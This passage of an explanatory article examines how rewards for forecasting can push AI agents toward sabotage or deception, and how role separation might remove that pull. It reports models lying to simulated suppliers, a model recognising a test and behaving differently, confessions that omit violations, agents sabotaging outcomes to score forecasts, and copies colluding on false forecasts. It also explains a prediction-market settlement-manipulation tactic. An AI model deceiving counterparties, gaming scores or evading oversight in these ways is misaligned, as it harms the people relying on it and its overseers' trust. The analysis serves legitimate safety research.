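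It is unclear how much the lies contributed to the scores. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance in the September comparison, $15,515, and Andon Labs says that it never lied. GPT-6 Sol lied and made $14,428, and Opus 5.5 lied and made $9,235. A model can evidently do well without lying, but the false soda quote shows that a particular lie can still be profitable. Opus 4.8 misbehaved less than earlier Claude models and also earned less. It wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7 at the same setting, so it had to condense its memory more than twice as often. Either its better behavior or its longer reasoning, with the extra condensing, could have lowered its earnings.

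More basically, the models may not have believed the suppliers were real. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled details of the paper describing it. The model suspected that its trading partners were fake, placed only small orders and finished twelfth. A model that suspects it is being tested might lie more freely because no real person would be hurt, or behave better because it expects someone to read its emails. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* makes the general point that a simulation doesn't prove how a model would behave in a live business.

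Andon Labs has since had AI agents run real businesses. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that three models each started five companies with $1,000 apiece, under rules that banned cold outreach and required easy refunds. All 15 companies lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, so an agent that did nothing would have beaten it. This could happen without any cheating, but a ranking by final profit couldn't distinguish a prudent agent from one that gave up.

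### A bet that traders could settle themselves

People who bet on an outcome may also be tempted to influence it. The best-documented recent case involves a Bitcoin contract that the prediction market Polymarket launched in February 2026. The contract pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start, and nothing otherwise. Chainlink, an outside data service, supplied the price used to settle the contract by averaging across major exchanges. A trader could bet on a rise, then buy enough Bitcoin in the last few seconds to lift the price above its starting point. The trader might lose a little money on the Bitcoin but would collect the full payout from the contract.

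Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found signs of such manipulation on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. After the launch, net order flow in the ten seconds before each close rose by about 50%. The increase was 3.9 times as large when the bet was nearly even, which is when a small price change is most likely to decide the outcome. Within ten seconds after a nearly even close, about a quarter of the price movement had reversed.

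They then treated the tenth of windows with the most unusual late trading, about 1,600 in all, as manipulated. In these windows, a side that the market had given at least a 90% chance of winning lost 34% of the time when the late trading ran against it, compared with 1% in normal windows. They identified 821 of roughly 243,000 accounts as likely manipulators. These accounts made $8.2 million in the suspect windows over two months and broke even otherwise. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million and professional market makers lost $0.6 million.

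The sums are less certain than they look, because Dai and colleagues identified the manipulators by their profits, without direct evidence of intent, and some of the 243,000 accounts will have been lucky. The 34% figure is also uncertain, since genuine news can bring heavy trading and change which side wins. The timing is harder to explain without manipulation, because news doesn't follow a five-minute schedule that starts when Polymarket launches a product, and prices don't usually snap back after news. Hedging by market makers is also an unlikely explanation, since they would have little left to hedge once one side was almost certain to win.

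Polymarket changed the contract after Bloomberg reported the study in July. From 14 August, the deciding price was an average over the last 60 seconds, so a ten-second push moved it only a sixth as far. The late surge in trading largely disappeared. Dai and colleagues also report that 921 accounts made $7.4 million in suspect windows during the 79 days before the change, but only $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Part of that fall would have happened anyway, because accounts chosen for their past winnings tend to do worse later. The drop in late trading is better evidence that the new rule worked, since it doesn't depend on which accounts the researchers picked.

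A longer window also seems to help. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract used the same settlement rule as the original five-minute one, but late order flow rose by only about 7% at its closes, and the price didn't reverse.

US law already addresses this risk through Core Principle 3 of the Commodity Exchange Act, which requires regulated exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". The Commodity Futures Trading Commission's staff reaffirmed this standard for event contracts in a 2026 advisory. The rule makes exchanges responsible for designing contracts that traders can't easily settle themselves, as Polymarket did with its change. A developer who scores an agent on a single reading of a status field could similarly check the field, the paperwork and the supplier's own records over several days.

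### Knowing the result and causing it

Trading on private knowledge is a different problem from influencing the outcome. Suppose an employee of the parts supplier learns that her company will sign, and buys "yes" in a market on the contract. She has an unfair advantage over the people who sell to her, but her trade moves the price towards the right answer. If she instead buys "no" and then talks her director out of signing, the price may end up just as accurate, but the manufacturer loses its contract. Ottaviani and Sørensen's model of company markets, described earlier, concerns traders who can influence the outcome in this way.

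In the Bitcoin data, a trader who knows something about Bitcoin's value moves the price to a level where it tends to stay, while a manipulator's push wears off in seconds. Dai and colleagues' model also implies that pushes make the Bitcoin price less informative, because other traders can no longer tell whether a late purchase reflects news. A trader who controls the settlement price can make her bet come true. Earlier research found that attempts to distort prediction-market prices soon faded and could even improve accuracy, but a trader who distorts only the market's price still loses when the event goes against her.

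Many events leave no such trace. Four Pillars, a research firm, mentions a Polymarket contract that drew about $80,000 in trading on whether Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, would say "Good Morning" in a speech. Anyone who had read the speech in advance would have had private knowledge, and Powell could have decided the result on the spot. Four Pillars doesn't allege that either happened. An observer couldn't have told the two apart from the price alone, because the outcome wouldn't have reversed ten seconds later.

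### Why the cases give no base rate

Dai and colleagues could follow individual accounts because Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain. Centralised exchanges and options markets have no such public record, so we can't infer much about how often people manipulate them from the lack of similar findings there. The Bitcoin contract also settles every five minutes, which gave the researchers thousands of windows to compare, whereas tampering with a one-off event leaves only one suspicious result.

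The agent cases were selected in a similar way. Andon Labs chose its examples from runs that produce thousands of messages each, and a lie that contradicts an earlier email is easier to find than an omission. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven physical vending machines run by agents, all in the offices of AI companies and others close to the industry, where customers probably watch the agent more closely than most shoppers would. CXBench's 55.5% has a proper denominator, but it is a rate for synthetic tasks that the benchmark's designers built around required steps.

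To estimate how often its own purchasing agent misleads someone, the manufacturer would have to audit a random sample of all finished contracts, including those that nobody complained about. If the agent misled someone in 1% of them, an audit of 300 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one case, provided the auditor could recognise it.

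## Giving forecasting, acting and reporting to separate roles

Role separation is meant to remove the incentive to produce misleading reports, whereas an audit finds them after someone has relied on them. Since no strictly proper scoring rule can leave a forecaster indifferent to the outcome, a developer who wants honest forecasts has to change who can act or who receives which reward. There are four main ways to do this.

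| Design | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A separate forecaster without tools | The means to change the event by acting | The effect of the forecast on people who read it |
| One model with a separate reward for its report | The reward for hiding misconduct | The misconduct |
| An adviser who forecasts while someone else decides | The reward for recommending a predictable failure | No reward for most details of the forecast |
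| Two forecasters scored against each other | The reward for making the event predictable | Gains from secret actions and private information |

### A forecaster that cannot act

Suppose the manufacturer uses two models. One negotiates and receives a reward of 1 if the contract is signed. The other reads the correspondence, estimates the probability of a signature and receives a Brier reward. The forecaster can't let the deal lapse because it has no email account, and the negotiator gains nothing if the deal fails.

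Separating the roles works only if the rewards are separate too. Suppose the developer trains the forecaster and the negotiator on a shared score, which is 1 for a signature minus twice the Brier penalty. If the forecaster says 10%, a signature lowers the shared score by 0.6, exactly as it did for a single agent with *k* = 2. The negotiator again has a reason to ignore the lawyer's email. Cicero also had separate modules for predicting, planning and writing that served one game score. A developer who trains the models separately but keeps whichever pair has the best combined score brings back a weaker form of the same incentive.

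Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a particularly strict version of this design. Their Predictor, part of a planned system called Scientist AI, takes a question with some context and returns a probability. The proposal has three stages:

1. Software labels each training record as either a fact, such as a measurement or a proved theorem, or something that someone said. An email from the negotiator would enter as "the agent wrote that the director approved the price". Whether the director did approve it remains an open question with its own probability.
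2. Training moves the Predictor towards the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for a fixed dataset and a broad starting distribution.
3. Separate code decides what to do with the answers. Before releasing a forecast, it asks the Predictor how much the release would raise the odds of a specified harm, and withholds the forecast if the increase reaches a set limit.

The central requirement is that training must never reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of what its answers bring about. This also applies to choosing which saved version to deploy. It seems to rule out a daily loop like FutureWorld's, which updates a model on the results of its own live forecasts. Those results could be used only as ordinary records in the dataset for a later training run. The Predictor may still forecast the consequences of its own answers.

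Any agency comes from code outside the Predictor, which must follow explicit criteria that people can audit. The code could, for instance, take proposed emails from an ordinary negotiating agent and send only those that the Predictor rates as safe. This would make the whole system an agent, but not the Predictor itself.

### The Predictor's safety argument

Training could still accidentally produce a Predictor that understates harm. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, even with the outside code checking its answers, using it would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than the designer allows. They prove that

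probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by training loss. *C* is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share. The proof is short, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether *C* and *R* are small.

Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be small because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor checks 100 safety-critical replies from a mental-health chatbot to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only 1 in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000 errors. They say this number is only illustrative and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a trained model's errors usually have common causes. A model that wrongly considers flattery harmless could approve thousands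 of flattering replies because of that one mistake, so *R* could be far larger than the example suggests.

They expect *C* to be small because nothing in training points towards the dangerous Predictors. In practice, researchers can't compute either quantity directly. They could disprove a claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar losses, but failing to find any wouldn't prove the claim.

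The argument also assumes that nobody chose the data or the starting distribution to steer events, and that a perfect Predictor would keep the total harm within the limit. The second assumption could fail because many forecasts that are acceptable individually could together cause more harm than the limit allows.

The formal definition of disinterest also has a gap, because it only requires a Predictor to treat alike any futures that are indistinguishable under the starting distribution. In one of the paper's examples, forecasts nudge a random walk to the left or right. A disinterested Predictor can't steer the walk towards a point on the right, because it would have to steer equally towards the matching point on the left. But it can steer the walk back to the centre, because the centre is its own mirror image.

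The argument doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, several interacting Predictors, or the safety of agents built on a Predictor. It wouldn't apply, for example, if a single honest but mistaken forecast led the manufacturer to pay an unnecessary deposit. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for the labelling software but no finished algorithm, and they leave empirical tests to future work.

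### When people act on the forecast

A forecaster without tools can still change events through the people who read its forecasts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on Scientist AI, suggested making predictions as though the system did not exist or did not affect the world. This prevents self-fulfilling forecasts, but the manufacturer would get a forecast that doesn't account for the manufacturer's response to it.

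The 2026 proposal is instead to find a forecast that stays correct after people react to it. If there are several, the outside code chooses among them by a stated criterion, such as the lowest risk of harm. But there may be none, as in Hudson's example of a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. Any forecast above 70% is too high because it triggers the extra care, and any forecast of 70% or less is too low because it doesn't.

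In such cases, Bengio and colleagues would let the code release the forecast with roughly the smallest error. Here that forecast is 70%, which is only 20 points off but leaves the patient without extra care. The code could withhold the forecast, but this would help only if the hospital gave extra care by default.

A separate forecaster also knows less than the agent it forecasts. The negotiator knows that it is holding back an approved concession, and the supplier's emails don't reveal this. The developer could show the forecaster the negotiator's private notes, but the negotiator writes those notes, and a reward for signatures gives it no reason to keep them accurate. The forecaster can treat the notes as claims rather than facts, which helps somewhat. The developer could also ask the negotiator itself for a forecast and change how its answers are rewarded.

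### One model with a separate reward for its report

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a model that produces a second output, called a *confession*, after its main answer. The confession records which explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

During training, a separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy, and this score never changes the reward for the main answer. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), four OpenAI researchers compare this to an anonymous tip line, except that a model that reports its own misconduct is rewarded for the report and also keeps any reward it got from the misconduct.

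An agent's report should neither lower nor raise its reward for the task. If admitting a forged entry reduced that reward, the agent would have a reason to deny it. If an accurate confession increased the reward, the agent might break a rule in some obvious way because obvious violations are easy to report accurately, much as an agent rewarded for accurate forecasts might fail on purpose because failure is easy to forecast.

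OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, it broke an instruction and failed to confess 4.4% of the time. That figure appears to be a share of all runs, not just those with a violation. If so, the share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke instructions. It would be about 9% if the model broke them in half of the runs and 44% if it broke them in a tenth.

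A second experiment gives better evidence that separate rewards matter. OpenAI had a weak model score both the answers and the confessions, so the model being trained could fool it with either. The weak model scored the answers higher as training went on, while a stronger evaluator found them getting worse. But the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its failures to follow instructions. OpenAI's explanation is that a true account with evidence is usually easier to produce than a convincing false one. This may not hold for omissions, because the agent only has to leave something out.

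According to OpenAI, most missed confessions came from confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed. The experiments were small, and OpenAI presents confessions as a way to detect misconduct, not to prevent it. Timing would matter a lot to the manufacturer. A confession after Wednesday's update might reveal the lawyers' objection while the manufacturer can still pay the deposit, but one on Friday might reveal the invented rival bid after the supplier has signed.

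The developer could easily undo the separation later by collecting confessions and then training the agent with penalties for whatever it admitted. This would again give the agent an incentive not to confess.

A developer could reward forecasts in the same way, by applying the success reward only to the agent's actions and the Brier reward only to the words that state the forecast. But the agent would still read its own forecast on later days. Suppose it tends to stop trying after writing "5%". That forecast then becomes accurate, and training reinforces it, although no action earned a reward for failure. To prevent this, the developer would also have to hide the forecast from the agent when it next acts.

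### An adviser who leaves the decision to someone else

The hospital could avoid its problem by asking for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, and then choosing. Neither forecast has to allow for the hospital's reaction. But the hospital will only see the result of the option it chooses, so a false forecast for the other option is never penalized. Under the Brier score, an honest forecaster expects a penalty of 0.16 if the patient gets extra care and 0.09 otherwise. A forecaster can therefore lower its expected penalty by falsely claiming that extra care would make things worse, so that the hospital doesn't provide it.

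Oesterheld and Conitzer study how to pay an adviser who recommends an action and forecasts its result. They prove that, apart from some edge cases, every rule that never rewards dishonesty amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the principal's project. In one of the simplest versions, an adviser who forecasts a value of *m* for a project that turns out to be worth *y* receives

*my* − *m*²/2.

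If he believes the project is worth *μ* on average, he expects a payoff of *mμ* − *m*²/2, which reaches its maximum of *μ*²/2 when he states *m* = *μ*. As long as values are positive, he does best by recommending the most valuable action and stating its value honestly. In effect, he buys *m* shares, each costing slightly more than the last. He stops when the next share would cost more than he thinks it is worth, so the number he buys reveals his estimate.

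If a signature is worth 1 and anything else 0, this payment is half the *k* = 1 reward from the earlier sections. That makes sense, because an adviser whose recommendation the principal always follows is in much the same position as an agent that chooses its own actions. The payment also makes the adviser want the contract signed, so he would have a reason to forge the entry if he had access to the purchasing system. Shares are no use for forecasts of a strike that the manufacturer wants him not to influence.

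The adviser has no incentive to reveal much else. Suppose one supplier would bring a certain profit of 50, and another would bring 0 or 100 with equal chances. If the adviser expected higher pay for recommending the first supplier, he would recommend it even when the second was slightly better on average. His expected pay must therefore be the same for both, so the principal can't add a reward for describing the risk. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a rule can strictly reward honesty only about the best action and its expected value, apart from predictions of evidence the principal already holds.

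For a yes-or-no contract this loses no information, because the expected value is the probability of a signature. But a manufacturer might also want to know how likely a very late delivery is. The adviser would have no reason to lie about that probability, but it would also have no incentive to estimate it.

With several advisers, the rules generally can't let any of them profit from the project's failure, so no adviser may bet against it. The rules also can't simply pay advisers for changing the principal's mind. If two pieces of evidence lead an adviser to the same expected value, he must earn the same amount from either, even if only one changes the best decision.

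The principal can get full forecasts for every option by choosing partly at random. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a scheme by Chen, Kash and colleagues that gives every option some chance of being chosen and divides the forecaster's score by the chosen option's chance. If the hospital randomly withheld extra care from one patient in 100, it would multiply the score for that patient's forecast by 100. The forecaster would then have no reason to favour either option, but the hospital would sometimes have to withhold care it believes a patient needs. Randomly withholding an agent's messages in practice games is much easier to accept.

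### Forecasters who compete

Hudson objects that shares require the principal to put a value on every outcome, which is often difficult, and proposes using two or more forecasters instead. With two, each receives its own score minus the other's. Suppose the true chance of an event is *q*, and the two forecasters state *p* and *r*. Under the Brier reward, the first expects −*q*(1 − *q*) − (*p* − *q*)² and the second expects −*q*(1 − *q*) − (*r* − *q*)². The difference for the first is

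(*r* − *q*)² − (*p* − *q*)².

The term *q*(1 − *q*), which rewarded a forecaster for making events predictable, cancels out. If both forecasters know *q* and state it, the difference between their scores is zero whatever *q* is. Each can guarantee an expected score of at least zero by being honest, because its own squared error relative to *q* is then zero and its rival's can't be negative. Since the two scores always add up to zero, each forecaster's expected score in equilibrium is exactly zero, whether or not the hospital provides extra care.

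The hospital also needs a way to choose when forecasts differ. One of Hudson's rules judges each option by the most favourable forecast anyone gives for it. Suppose both forecasters falsely say that 95% of patients would die with extra care. If one switches to the true 20%, the hospital provides the care, and the honest forecaster expects to gain 0.75² = 0.56 while the other loses the same amount. A forecaster who exaggerates an option's benefits also risks losing, because the hospital may choose that option and an honest rival would then score better.

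Hudson proves that this kind of zero-sum scoring is the only symmetric method that works, so these incentives are unlikely to arise by accident. In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson deliberately trained models with rewards for influencing the decision. Without competition, their forecasts for the chosen action became more accurate, but accuracy across all actions fell after an early rise, and the decision maker's results levelled off. Accuracy across all actions and the decision maker's results both kept improving when the models competed.

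All this assumes that the forecasters can influence events only through their forecasts. Suppose two forecasters both put the chance of a signature at 70%, but one secretly has an email account. If that one uses the account to ruin the deal and forecasts 0%, while its rival still says 70%, it scores 0.7² = 0.49 instead of zero. Under an ordinary Brier reward, the same sabotage would have gained it only 0.21, so competition more than doubles the incentive to sabotage.

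In general, a secret action that moves the chance from *q* to *q*′ in either direction earns (*q*′ − *q*)². A competing forecaster can therefore gain by making an event less predictable. Lowering a 95% chance to 50% would lower a lone forecaster's score by 0.20, but it would earn a competing forecaster 0.20 if its rival didn't know. If both forecasters can see a complete record of each other's actions before they forecast, both will update their forecasts and the gain disappears. A developer who uses competing forecasters should therefore take away their tools or provide such a record.

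Private information causes a similar problem even if neither forecaster acts to change the outcome. Suppose one forecaster knows the hospital's true risks and its rival always says 50%. The informed forecaster expects to outscore its rival by 0.16 if the patient goes without extra care and by 0.09 otherwise, so it again prefers the worse option. Hudson assumes for the main results that the forecasters have the same information, and leaves the case where they don't to later work.

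Two copies of one model would share most of their knowledge, but they might also coordinate on false forecasts. If both state the same false forecast, both score zero, just as they would if both were honest. Normally, either one could gain by switching to the truth, but a copy that expects the other to make the same choice would see no such gain. If both copies also wanted a particular outcome, perhaps because another copy was negotiating the contract, they could mislead the principal without lowering their scores. Different models would probably find this harder to coordinate, but they would also know different things.

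### The cost in accuracy

The best direct comparison comes from Damani and colleagues, who tested their joint training against a separate classifier that estimated whether answers were right.

| Calibration error | HotpotQA | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for right answers only | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Joint training | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Joint training was better calibrated in both cases, but the classifier achieved nearly nine-tenths of the improvement. That small loss of calibration seems acceptable for a developer worried about deliberate failure. However, these models were answering questions, so the classifier could read both the question and the finished answer. A forecaster watching a negotiation has to predict what another model will do over several days, so the loss could be greater.

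But agents often make poor use of what they know about themselves. Kaddour and colleagues (February 2026) asked agents for their chances of success before, during and after a task. Some succeeded 22% of the time but predicted 77%. An agent that said 77% for every task would have a Brier score of 0.47 (lower is better). An outsider who knew only the agent's past record and always said 22% would score 0.17. The outsider couldn't tell easy tasks from hard ones, but its forecasts would be more useful for deciding how often to pay for a backup supplier.

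The Scientist AI Predictor would probably cost far more than a classifier, because a developer would have to train it from scratch on newly labelled data. Bengio and colleagues don't want to start from an existing language model, since such models have learned to imitate people, but they suggest adapting one as a cheaper experiment.

### Testing separation directly

None of these studies compares separate and combined roles in a task where the agent can influence someone else. A researcher could make this comparison with a simulated supplier and four training arrangements.

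| | Combined reward | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|
| One model | Acts and forecasts for success minus twice the Brier penalty | Actions earn the success reward; forecasts earn the Brier reward |
| Two models | Both earn success minus twice the Brier penalty | The negotiator earns the success reward; the forecaster earns the Brier reward |

Comparing columns would show the effect of separating the rewards, and comparing rows would show the effect of using two models. A fifth group, trained only to get signatures and never asked for a forecast, would provide a baseline. The suppliers should range from easy to nearly impossible, because the combined reward favours failure only when the agent's best chance of a signature is below 50%.

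After training, the researcher would show the negotiator a forecast of either 10% or 90%, chosen at random and presented as the real one. Since the number would be unrelated to the supplier, any difference in signatures would come from the negotiator's reaction to it. If low numbers reduced signatures only under the combined reward, that reward would be the likely cause. If they also reduced signatures under separate rewards, the developer should hide forecasts from the negotiator. Detecting a fall from 70% to 65% with 80% power would take about 1,400 negotiations per condition. The researcher should also train each reward arrangement several times.

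The separate forecaster should see only the emails in some runs and also the negotiator's private notes in others. The difference in its Brier score would measure how much the missing information worsens its forecasts, and checking the notes for false statements would show whether the negotiator misleads the forecaster. The researcher should also count false statements to the supplier, since all four arrangements still reward the negotiator for a signature it won by inventing a rival bid.
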